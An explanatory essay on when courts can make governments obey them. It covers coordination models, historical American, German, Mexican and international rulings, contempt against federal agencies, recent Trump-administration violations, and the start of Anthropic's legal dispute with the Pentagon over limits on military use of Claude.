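The ruler can also keep robbing indefinitely. If groups A and B each expect the other to do nothing, neither gains by resisting alone. The payoffs and the ruler's character are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what each group expects the other to do.

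### What a public ruling adds

In real disputes, citizens disagree about what counts as robbery. Group B may honestly believe that group A deserved it, and the ruler will give reasons why it did. Even if both groups privately think the ruler has gone too far, neither can be sure that the other agrees.

A public ruling helps with both difficulties. It identifies a particular act as over the line, and because everyone hears it, each group knows the other has heard it too. The ruling changes what each group expects the other to do, but not the numbers in the table. Hadfield and Weingast extend this idea to law in general in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014). In their account, a legal order needs a recognised body to declare which acts are wrong, but ordinary people can do much of the punishing.

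Cason and Mui tested the effect of communication in a game with more than 500 students. When the players changed partners every round and the two citizens could not communicate, the leader committed robbery 92.5 per cent of the time. Letting the citizens exchange one private message about whether they intended to resist cut the rate to 75.3 per cent. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds, without messages, cut it to 67.4 per cent. With both messages and fixed groups, the rate fell below 45 per cent.

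The message from the citizen who profited mattered most. The two citizens jointly defeated the leader 48 to 70 per cent of the time when both said they would resist, but at most 4 per cent of the time when she did not say so. Leaders also punished disloyalty. In one version of the experiment, the leader kept robbing in 22 games after the favoured citizen resisted the opening robbery, and in 18 of them he made her the next victim. When the experimenters hid from the leader which citizen had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

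The messages in the experiment were private promises between two players, whereas a court ruling is public and reveals only what the judges think. The experiment therefore supports the model but does not test a court. It does suggest watching how a president's own party and voters react when he loses a case, because they gain from the policy and their objections would hurt him most.

Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply the same reasoning to the administrators who carry out a ruler's illegal orders. Officials who fear punishment once the ruler loses power have a reason to carry out those orders slowly. The ruler may then choose a legal policy that his staff will carry out energetically over an illegal one he likes better. These officials also face a coordination problem, since the ruler can dismiss one official who refuses more easily than a whole department. A court ruling that the policy is illegal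 makes later punishment more likely, and everyone in the department hears of it on the same day. All of this assumes that the ruler needs people to carry out his orders, which AI may change.

### Public support and visibility

*Transparency and Judicial Deference* (2004), a chapter of the political scientist Georg Vanberg's book on Germany, argues that elected majorities obey a constitutional court when the public supports the court and enough citizens are likely to notice if politicians evade its ruling. This resembles Becker's condition for deterring crime, with votes in place of fines. A government compares what it would gain by evading the ruling with the votes it would lose if voters found out, multiplied by the chance that they do.

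In a 2020 survey, 80 per cent of respondents expressed strong trust in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, compared with 57 per cent for parliament. Politicians have still evaded the court's rulings when one of the two conditions was missing, and Vanberg gives an example for each condition in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*.

In 1992 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a fixed subsidy for political parties that won at least 2 per cent of the vote. Parliament replaced it in 1994 with a payment of one mark per vote, plus an extra 0.30 marks for each of a party's first five million votes. Several constitutional lawyers pointed out that the bonus did much the same as the old subsidy, and fifteen Social Democratic members refused to vote for it on constitutional grounds. But few voters follow the formula for party subsidies, so parliament had little reason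 to fear a public backlash.

Publicity did not help Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in its dispute with Bavaria over crucifixes, because so much of the Bavarian public opposed its ruling. In August 1995 the court ruled that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every elementary classroom. The state's premier vowed to keep them, more than 30,000 people demonstrated in Munich, and a petition against the ruling gathered over 700,000 signatures. That December the Bavarian parliament passed a new rule that again put a cross in every classroom but told school principals to seek a compromise if parents objected.

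American legislators have evaded rulings as well. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court barred Congress from overruling executive agencies by a vote of one house. Over the next ten years, Congress passed more than 200 new statutes containing such vetoes. The agencies had their own reasons to accept them, and hardly anyone else was paying attention.

Judges can anticipate noncompliance. Vanberg found that public opinion, the interests of the governing majority and the visibility of the issue all influence what the German court decides. Sternberg and colleagues analysed its cases from 1974 to 2010 and found that it sided with the opposition more often when the public shared the opposition's view. The judges may be protecting their authority, or they may share the opinions of the people around them. Comparing Germany's court with France's less popular Conseil constitutionnel, Sternberg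 also argues that judges choose their wording strategically, because clear language puts pressure on a government and vague language can hide its failure to comply. A court that avoids unpopular rulings and words the awkward ones loosely will have a good compliance record because its rulings are easier to comply with.

Judges can also try to attract public attention. Staton (2004), in *When Judges Go Public*, examined which constitutional decisions Mexico's Supreme Court announced in press releases. The court publicised decisions striking down policies significantly more often than decisions upholding them. It struck down important federal policies least often, but was most likely to publicise those decisions when it did. This fits the idea that judges want public attention when they confront someone powerful, though such decisions are also bigger news, and the pattern doesn't show that publicity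 made anyone obey. Compliance in Mexico varied a great deal. President Ernesto Zedillo carried out one Supreme Court order within hours, while Víctor Cervera, the governor of Yucatán, defied a court for nearly a month.

### Five American orders

In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. It ordered the state to reverse the conviction of Samuel Worcester, a missionary sentenced to four years' hard labour for living there without a state licence. Georgia's officials kept him in prison. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to press them, but he never formally disobeyed the Court, because its term ended before anyone could ask him to enforce the judgment. His famous remark that Chief Justice John Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it is probably a later invention.

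Georgia's governor pardoned Worcester in January 1833. Jackson's administration was by then facing a revolt in South Carolina over tariffs and wanted the quarrel with Georgia to end. The Cherokee gained nothing from the ruling. US troops drove them west in 1838, and about 4,000 died. In the model, B resists because it might be robbed next, but white Georgians wanted the Cherokee's land and had no reason to fear losing their own the same way.

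*Ex parte Merryman* (1861) arose six weeks into the Civil War, when soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer suspected of helping to destroy railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus, which ordered the general holding Merryman, George Cadwalader, to bring him to court and justify the detention. Cadwalader refused, saying President Abraham Lincoln had authorised him to suspend habeas corpus. Taney sent a marshal to seize Cadwalader for contempt, but the guards would not let the marshal into the fort. Taney then wrote an opinion saying that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus and had it delivered to Lincoln, who carried on with the arrests.

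The army handed Merryman to the civilian authorities that summer, and prosecutors never tried him. Four years earlier, Taney had written the *Dred Scott* decision, which denied that black Americans could be citizens. Few Northerners would have sided with him against Lincoln, especially during a war.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that he had no power to do this. Truman and Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary who was running the mills for him, could have kept them. Truman thought the decision was wrong, but he returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

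Truman was unpopular when he gave up the mills, with an approval rating of around 30 per cent. But he had been just as unpopular in April and May, when he kept them despite attacks from newspapers and members of Congress. Politics alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why he gave way on the day of the ruling, which makes *Youngstown* better evidence of constraint than most famous cases.

In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Richard Nixon to give tapes of his conversations to the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in and its cover-up. Nixon could have refused or burned the tapes, and his lawyer had declined to promise that he would obey. About eight hours after the ruling, the lawyer announced that Nixon would comply. One tape showed that Nixon had tried to use the CIA to block the FBI's investigation. His remaining support among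 Republicans in Congress collapsed, and he resigned sixteen days after the ruling.

Nixon already knew what defiance might lead to. The previous October he had ordered his attorney general to dismiss an earlier prosecutor who was demanding tapes. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. A lower-ranking official then carried out the order, and the public reaction was so fierce that Nixon gave up those tapes within days. The 1974 ruling was also hard to dismiss as partisan, because Nixon had appointed three of the eight justices who joined it. The people who turned against him at the end were the beneficiaries in the model.

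A federal court's desegregation ruling was enforced in Little Rock, Arkansas, because a president sent soldiers. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of Central High School, although the court had approved their admission. When a judge ordered him to stop, he withdrew the Guard and left the students to face a mob. President Dwight Eisenhower had shown little enthusiasm for school desegregation and could have let the matter drop. Instead he took command of the Guard from Faubus and sent about 1,000 paratroopers, who escorted the students inside. Arkansas voters re-elected Faubus in 1958, and he closed the city's high schools for that school year.

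Because we know how these five disputes ended, we can easily assume that a court that lost must have lacked support, and there are no polls from 1832 or 1861 to check that assumption. The best quantitative evidence from the United States is what happened in the thousands of Southern school districts that received no paratroopers.

### School desegregation after Brown

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, in *The Hollow Hope* (1991), reported what share of black children in the eleven states of the old Confederacy went to school with white children:

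| School year | Share of black children |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32% |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

Ten years after *Brown*, only about one black child in eighty in these states attended school with any white children. In the border states, where white opposition was weaker, more than half did. Rosenberg attributes the later rise mainly to Congress. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the federal government to cut off money to segregated schools, and a law passed the following year greatly increased the federal funding they could lose. He concludes that courts can almost never produce major social reform by themselves. They succeed when others reward compliance, punish defiance, or want a court order as an excuse for doing what they already think necessary.

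This is roughly what the coordination model predicts. Southern states kept most black citizens from voting, and the white voters who could have punished a governor for defying *Brown* mostly wanted him to defy it.

Some critics object that Rosenberg gives the courts too little credit for the second decade. The steepest rise, from 32 to 86 per cent in two years, came after the Supreme Court ordered school districts in 1968 to produce plans that worked and in 1969 to desegregate at once. But by then the Court had the support of Congress and federal money, so Rosenberg can accept this and keep most of his argument.

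The harder question is whether Congress would have acted in 1964 without *Brown*. Rosenberg looked for signs that the ruling had inspired activists or increased press coverage of civil rights, and found few. The historian David Garrow replied that *Brown* had encouraged the black leaders of Montgomery, Alabama, before they began their bus boycott in 1955. Michael Klarman, a legal historian, argued that *Brown* drove Southern politicians to extremes, and that the televised violence that followed turned Northern voters in favour of civil rights laws. If Klarman is right, the ruling mattered a great deal, but not in the way the justices had intended. Rosenberg's figures cannot settle this, but they show how little the judgment achieved in its first ten years, when most of the officials who had to carry it out opposed it.

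### Rulings between states

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, is weaker still because it has no marshals and there is no world electorate. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels against Nicaragua's government and mining the country's harbours. It ordered the United States to stop and pay compensation.

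The Reagan administration had already walked out of the proceedings. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the rebels, and the funding went ahead. Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to enforce the ruling, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly called for compliance by 94 votes to 3 but could not compel it. The United States never paid compensation, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped the claim.

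The legal scholar Constanze Schulte found in a 2004 review that states had generally complied with the final judgments of the International Court of Justice but had often ignored its interim orders, which it issues while a case is pending. One such order, in March 2022, required Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine and had no visible effect.

Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, also legal scholars, explain the successes with a version of the coordination model. Two states that disagree about a border usually both prefer some settlement to a war, and a ruling gives them a line to settle on. After the ICJ awarded the Aouzou Strip to Chad in February 1994, Libya, which had fought over the territory for years, withdrew its troops within four months. The parties to such a dispute can coordinate without a third country to punish the loser. The United States did not need Nicaragua's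 agreement on anything, so it had nothing to gain from the 1986 ruling.

States also choose which disputes to submit. Eric Posner and John Yoo, two law professors sceptical of independent international courts, found in 2005 that states obeyed the International Court of Justice more often when both sides had agreed to bring the particular case. A state that agrees to let judges decide a dispute has usually decided that it can accept losing.

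### When judges depend on the ruler

The coordination model assumes a ruling carries information. Suppose citizens think a new decree is as likely to be illegal as legal. If an independent court strikes down nine in ten illegal decrees and one in ten legal ones, its approval lowers the probability that this decree is illegal from 50 to 10 per cent. Approval from a court that approves everything leaves the probability at 50 per cent. Citizens who mistake such a court for an independent one will be falsely reassured and may decide not to resist. Hamilton saw this danger, writing that liberty had nothing to fear from the judiciary alone but everything to fear from its union with either of the other branches.

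Courts that depend on a ruler can still constrain other people. Vanberg describes how Russia's regional governments routinely ignored the Constitutional Court, in one case refusing even to publish its rulings. In late 2001 President Vladimir Putin pushed through a law that set strict deadlines for compliance and penalties for regional governments, but exempted federal institutions, including his own. A ruler may also leave judges some independence because his supporters want somewhere to complain if he cheats them, though this protects other citizens only by accident.

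Hamilton argued that judges whom the people elected for fixed terms would be too anxious to please them. Mexico has recently moved towards this kind of court. A 2024 constitutional reform replaced appointed federal judges with elected ones. Turnout at the first election, in June 2025, was about 13 per cent. Committees named by the president and by Congress, which her party controlled, had selected most of the candidates. Chambers' *Litigation 2026*, a guide for lawyers, attributes the reform to presidential frustration with rulings against the government's energy and infrastructure policies.

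The reform also limits the *amparo*, the lawsuit with which Mexicans challenge laws and official acts that violate their rights. Judges may no longer grant injunctions or *amparo* judgments with general effect against a law, so a successful challenge protects only the person who sued, and officials can keep applying the law to others. Under Weingast's model, this weakens resistance even if the judge is brave, because each victim has to sue alone and other citizens have less reason to treat her victory as their own.

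## What a court can do when a government disobeys

When the US government ignores a federal judge's order, the judge can take increasingly severe measures, but she depends on other people at every stage. The plaintiff has to notice the breach, officials have to testify, a higher court has to let the judge continue, and marshals have to carry out any arrest.

### From a missed deadline to contempt

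The plaintiff starts by filing a motion to enforce the order. The judge often responds by making the order more specific, with deadlines and progress reports. She can rarely tell whether an agency is short of staff or stalling, because courts seldom allow discovery against agencies. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo 2018) mentions a judge who spent six years revising his orders before the health department gave Medicare patients clearer notices of denied benefits.

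In a current example, Congress told the Justice Department to publish the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, but the department skipped the documents in foreign languages. Katie Phang, a journalist, sued. On 25 June 2026 Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to start reviewing those documents by 2 July. When the deadline passed, Phang asked him to hold Todd Blanche, the head of the department, in contempt. In September Sullivan called her request premature and set a new deadline, then paused it so the department could go to the appeals court. IBTimes UK's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review* (2026) reports that the appeals court refused on 28 October to put the review on hold. By then, nearly four months after the first deadline, the two sides were still arguing about whether the review had to begin.

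If a breach continues, the judge can order the government to "show cause", meaning explain why she should not hold it in contempt. The government's lawyers have to answer, and they know only what their clients tell them. The judge can also demand sworn statements or summon officials to testify. The government often then asks an appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order requiring a lower judge to do something or to stop.

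The judge's next step is civil contempt, which means imposing a fine that grows until the party obeys, or jailing someone until it does. This works well on companies. When the Russian investment group Alfa refused to honour an agreement with Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, a federal judge in New York fined it $100,000 a day and said the daily fine would double every month. After a year it would have reached about $410 million a day. Alfa complied within two weeks of the first fine.

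Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so a defendant can be punished even after complying. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person wilfully broke a clear order, and a defendant who faces more than six months in prison can insist on a jury. People must obey an order until a court lifts it, so they can be convicted of disobeying it even if a higher court later decides that the judge should never have issued it.

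### Marshals, prosecutors and pardons

The US Marshals Service arrests people for contempt and oversees the collection of fines. It is part of the Justice Department, and the president can dismiss its leaders. But a statute requires marshals to carry out all federal court orders, and the law protects ordinary deputies from dismissal without cause. Parrillo found no sign in any case since the Civil War that a president might call the marshals off. He thinks a president who did so would cause a constitutional crisis and might lose it. This is a guess, because judges have hardly ever sent marshals after a federal official.

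If the marshals refused, a judge could try to appoint someone else. The federal rules of civil procedure let her name another person to serve many of her orders, and some lawyers argue that this power extends to arrests for civil contempt. Nobody has tried this against a cabinet secretary. The appointee would have to get past the secretary's bodyguards, much as Taney's marshal had to get past the guards at the fort in 1861.

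Criminal contempt also needs a prosecutor. Under Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the judge brings the charge by giving the accused notice of the essential facts. She must then normally ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and if it declines, she must appoint another lawyer. Just Security's *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* (2026), an article highly critical of the Trump administration, argues that the judge therefore never needs the executive's permission. The Supreme Court accepted court-appointed prosecutors in 1987, but Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, and two current justices have shown sympathy for his view.

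The president can pardon criminal contempt. Donald Trump did this in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff convicted of defying an order to stop detaining people merely because he suspected they were in the country illegally. Pardons do not cover civil contempt, so an official who expects the president to protect him has more to fear from it. But a court can use civil contempt only to make someone do what he is still able to do.

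If a court fines an agency, the government can claim sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can take money from it without its consent. The Constitution also forbids spending that Congress has not approved. Parrillo thinks an agency could probably pay a contempt fine out of its existing budget if a court rejected the immunity claim. A judge could fine the responsible official instead, but governments almost always reimburse their employees, as American cities do for their police.

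A judge needs neither marshals nor money to appoint a monitor, make the government pay the plaintiff's legal costs, or decide a disputed point against it, although an agency that ignored the first ruling may ignore the next one too. She can also stop believing what the government tells her. Judges traditionally presume that officials have acted properly, but Just Security reports that many have become reluctant to do so. The government appears in thousands of cases, so losing that presumption could hurt it more than most fines would.

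### What happened to agencies in contempt

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied what judges do when federal agencies disobey them. Because published appeal decisions reveal little about this, he and his research assistants also searched trial-court opinions and docket sheets, which list everything filed in a case. They found more than 650 opinions in which a court seriously considered holding a federal agency in contempt, almost all written after 1945. In 67 of these, a court had made a contempt finding at some point in the case. Docket sheets going back to about 1990 yielded more than 1,400 lawsuits in which someone had sought contempt, about one a week, and another 15 contempt findings. Parrillo obtained further documents, some from paper archives, for about fifty of the most important suits. He also interviewed about a dozen lawyers with long experience of such cases to check that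 he had not missed an important one.

That makes about 80 findings of contempt. The punishments were far rarer:

| Sanction | How often judges tried it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the agency | 13 occasions | Higher courts or similar bodies blocked the fines, except for three small ones that nobody appealed |
| Jail for an official | 4 cases, including credible threats | No official spent more than a few hours in custody |
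| Fine on an official | 9 cases | Three stuck against disobedient agencies, at $2,000 to $6,500 in 2017 dollars |

State governments do not get the same protection. Pennsylvania's welfare department paid more than $1.2 million in contempt fines in the early 1980s and never got the money back.

In 1951 Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer, who would run the seized steel mills for Truman a year later, used what Parrillo calls "hardball tactics" to avoid obeying a judgment over the ownership of a shipping company. An appeals court came within two days of jailing him, but Supreme Court justices repeatedly postponed the punishment, and the plaintiffs settled for much less than they had won. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, accused his colleagues of signalling that they were unwilling to punish a government that broke the law.

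Higher courts almost never said such punishments were illegal, and usually found some narrow fault in the particular case instead. Parrillo thinks judges had practical reasons to hold back, since it is hard to identify the guilty person in a large agency, and jailing its head would disrupt work unrelated to the lawsuit. But judges also had reasons not to admit they were holding back. An official may worry about jail even when the chance is tiny, and judges may want to keep the punishment available for someone who defies them openly.

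By Becker's formula, the expected penalty for a federal official who ignored a court was close to zero. Yet agencies mostly tried to comply, or at least to look as if they were trying. Parrillo attributes this to shame. Federal officials work among people who believe in obeying courts, and a contempt finding marks an official in front of them as someone who doesn't. The Justice Department's lawyers, who represent most agencies, also press them to comply, because the lawyers have their own reputations with judges to protect. A report on the Environmental Protection Agency found that its managers took the threat of contempt personally "even though the threat is not real". Parrillo also describes agencies that moved quickly after a mere motion for contempt, having done nothing for a long time. The timing fits his theory, though some of these agencies may have been about to act anyway.

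Parrillo gave two conditions for shame to work. First, disobedience has to seem rare, because people feel less ashamed of doing what everyone does. Judges may therefore avoid making too many contempt findings. Second, the official must care what people who believe in obeying courts think. Parrillo warned in 2018 that polarisation might one day lead members of a party to see no shame in a contempt finding against one of their own. The second Trump administration has tested both conditions.

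### Counting violations in 2025 and 2026

The most careful national count comes from the Associated Press, which used court records (Thanawala 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*). In the Trump administration's first 15 months, district judges ruled that it was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits over policies such as mass layoffs, deportations and spending cuts. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration, a high rate for a party that judges used to trust. Scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent president. Their memories are weaker evidence than a count, and the administration has had more orders to break because it has faced more than 700 lawsuits.

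The administration eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the disobedience, or both.

The White House replied that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that it would keep complying with "lawful" ones. Will Chamberlain, of the conservative Article III Project, told Thanawala that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". The 15 cases give him some support, and of the judges who found violations, 22 were Democratic appointees and 7 were Republican appointees. But a party that expects to win an appeal must still obey the order in the meantime or ask a court to suspend it. If officials could decide for themselves which rulings are lawful, court orders would not bind them. In the other 16 lawsuits, moreover, no higher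 court had sided with the administration.

In most of the violations, government lawyers argued over the meaning of words or said that the conduct fell outside the order, rather than openly refusing to comply. For instance, Judge William Smith had barred the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster funding depend on a state's help with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition in some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned the ruling. Smith called this "ham-handed". Such tactics make it harder for the public to tell when a government has disobeyed a court, and the coordination model depends on the public being able to tell.

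Counts of violations in detention cases are much higher. Besides the 31 lawsuits, Thanawala reports more than 250 instances of noncompliance in petitions by individual immigrants. For example, officials had kept people locked up past the release date a judge had set, or failed to return their property. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, published a list of 96 orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated in 74 cases that month. His colleagues had compiled it in a hurry, and he thought the true number was higher. By late February his count had passed 200. In New Jersey the Justice Department admitted to more than 50 violations in about 550 detention cases since early December.

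These totals cannot be added together or ranked. Thanawala's 31 are whole lawsuits, most of them about policies that affect many people, and each counts once no matter how often the government broke the order. Schiltz counted orders, so a detainee whom ICE first moved out of the state and then released late could appear twice. His list covers one state in one month, and some of his cases may also be among the 250. The violations also vary in seriousness, from filing a document late to flying someone to a foreign prison. Just Security's tracker is broader still because it includes cases in which judges questioned the honesty of the government's statements, whether or not the government had broken an order.

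Parrillo identified about 80 contempt findings over some seven decades. As a rough comparison, judges found violations in 31 policy lawsuits in 15 months. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, because ruling that the government has violated an order is a milder step than finding it in contempt. Still, officials can hardly keep thinking of disobedience as rare.

### The flights to El Salvador

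On 14 March 2025 Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that earlier presidents had invoked only in wartime. It ordered the removal of Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He did not publish it until the next afternoon. By then lawyers for some of the men had heard of the plan and sued in Washington, and Judge James Boasberg had called a hearing for 5 p.m.

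Boasberg asked whether any removals were imminent, and the government's lawyer said he did not know. According to Just Security, the judge adjourned at 5:22 so that the lawyer could find out. One plane left at 5:25 and another at 5:45. About an hour later, Boasberg told the lawyer that anyone covered by the proclamation who was in the air had to come back to the United States. His written order, issued at 7:25, barred the government from "removing" the men but did not repeat the instruction about planes. The planes stopped in Honduras and then flew on to El Salvador, where the men spent four months in a notoriously violent prison.

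The government says it complied because Boasberg's written order, issued after the men had left the country, replaced his spoken one. One appeals judge, Justin Walker, later accepted this reading, but the evidence against it is strong. The written order began with the words "As discussed in today's hearing". A Justice Department lawyer who had watched the hearing emailed the agencies that evening that they had to return anyone in the air, and warned them about contempt. American officials brought home the women on board after El Salvador refused to accept them, so they could have brought back the men too. Nobody asked Boasberg what he had meant, although his chambers had been answering the government's emails all day.

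In early April the Supreme Court ruled that the men had sued in the wrong court, which ended Boasberg's order. It also said that the government had to give people notice and time to challenge such removals. Boasberg could still try to punish anyone who had disobeyed the order while it was in force. Later that month he found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt. He offered to drop the matter if the government took custody of the men again.

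The appeals court suspended Boasberg's inquiry within days, and in August a three-judge panel cancelled the finding by 2 to 1. According to JURIST's *DC Circuit halts contempt case over Tren de Aragua deportations*, Judge Neomi Rao objected that Boasberg was using the threat of prosecution to enforce an order that no longer existed. In November, the D.C. Circuit's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025) denied a rehearing by the full court, but most of the judges made clear that Boasberg could continue his inquiry.

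Boasberg resumed the inquiry five days later. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said under oath that she had decided to hand the men over after receiving legal advice. The advice came from Blanche, then the Justice Department's second-in-command, and his deputy, Emil Bove. Boasberg ordered two lawyers to testify in December, one of them a whistleblower who had left the department, but the appeals court stopped him again.

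On 14 April 2026 Rao and Walker ordered Boasberg to end the inquiry. Rao called the inquiry "a legal dead end", according to CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights*. She wrote that his order had been too unclear to support a criminal charge and that he was intruding on decisions about national security. Judge Michelle Childs dissented at length, arguing that courts need the contempt power to preserve the law. It was the fourth time in a year that two Trump appointees had stopped the inquiry, according to Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry into Alien Enemies Act* (2026).

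The full court set that ruling aside on 22 June and agreed to rehear the case (Eakin, 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*). In July the government asked it either to end the inquiry or to forbid live testimony. The judges heard three hours of argument on 29 September, and many sounded sceptical of the government. Judge Cornelia Pillard said the case was about whether courts are "at the mercy of the executive" (Associated Press, 2026, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*). The government's lawyer proposed that Boasberg refer Noem for contempt and leave everyone else alone (Law360, *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*). Noem had by then left office. The judges gave no date for a ruling and had not ruled by early December.

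More than twenty months after the flights, Boasberg has not charged anyone. The inquiry has followed the pattern in Parrillo's study: a trial judge was willing to act, and higher judges stepped in before any punishment. The case fits Parrillo's account of shame less well. Blanche now runs the Justice Department, and Bove is a federal appeals judge, so the accusation doesn't seem to have hurt either man's standing with the people who decide on promotions. Even Just Security, which believes that both men committed contempt, doubts that a criminal trial would be the best response. It would settle for a public judicial opinion setting out what they did, which would also be a form of shaming.

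### Summoning the head of ICE

Threats of contempt worked better in Minnesota. The administration had sent thousands of immigration agents there, and hundreds of the people they arrested asked federal judges to free them. In mid-January 2026, Schiltz gave the government a week to either hold a bond hearing for one of them, Juan T.R., or release him. When it did neither, Schiltz, a Republican appointee who once clerked for Scalia, ordered Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, to appear in person that Friday and explain why he should not be held in contempt. Schiltz promised to cancel the hearing if ICE released the man first. ICE did so within two days, and Schiltz canceled the hearing and published his list of violated orders.

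Another Minnesota judge, Laura Provinzino, tried a small fine in February. She had ordered ICE to free a man in Minnesota and return his property, but ICE released him in Texas without his identity papers. She held a government lawyer in civil contempt and set a fine of $500 a day until the man had his papers. He got them before the fine began.

Both judges wanted something the government could still do and would lose little by doing. Lyons could avoid a humiliating court appearance by freeing one man out of thousands. Boasberg had no similar option to offer once the men were in a Salvadoran prison and the Supreme Court had ended his order. He could only punish, which gave senior officials a strong reason to fight. Speed also mattered, because Schiltz gave Lyons only a few days, which left little time for an appeal. In Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis ordered the Border Patrol commander Gregory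 Bovino to report to her every weekday after complaints that his agents were violating her limits on tear gas. An appeals court cancelled the meetings before the first one.

The threats did not make ICE obey the next order. On 26 February Schiltz wrote that he knew of no other time when a federal court had needed to threaten the government with contempt "again and again and again". Some of the violations came from overwork. One government lawyer in Minnesota told a judge she wished he would hold her in contempt so that she could get a full night's sleep. Scholars of the managerial school would recommend more lawyers and better procedures, which would surely help. But Schiltz blamed the administration for the shortage of lawyers, because it had sent in thousands of agents without preparing for the lawsuits that were bound to follow. Agents can arrest hundreds more people in the same week that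 a judge frees one detainee by summoning an official.

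## Courts and national security: Anthropic against the Pentagon

American judges often dismiss lawsuits about spying or war without deciding whether the government broke the law. Mass surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets, two of the most feared uses of AI, fall into these categories. The main test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to permit either use.

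### Why security cases end early

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They often spoke to people the government was likely to be watching, and some had begun flying abroad to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. They could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or certainly would, and their spending to avoid that possibility did not count as an injury.

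People can rarely prove that they are under secret surveillance, so they usually need a leak to challenge it in court. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked an order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now sue. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection illegal, and within weeks Congress voted to end it.

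The government can also withhold evidence under the state-secrets privilege, which covers information whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, the Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained hardly anything about the secret equipment. The privilege can also end a case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, spent years establishing that it could sue over NSA surveillance, but an appeals court dismissed its case in 2021 because the government would have needed secret evidence to defend itself.

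A plaintiff who gets past both obstacles still faces deference, the practice of accepting the executive's judgment about what is dangerous. Judges have good reasons to defer, since they have no intelligence staff and a mistake could get people killed. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court said that national security did not excuse judges from doing their job, but it accepted the government's view that even teaching a terrorist group to settle disputes peacefully could help the group, and it upheld a law that made such teaching a crime.

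Anthropic avoided the first two obstacles. It was losing business, which was plainly an injury, and the government publicly filed the full official record of its decision. The case therefore depended largely on how much judges would defer to the government.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

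That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

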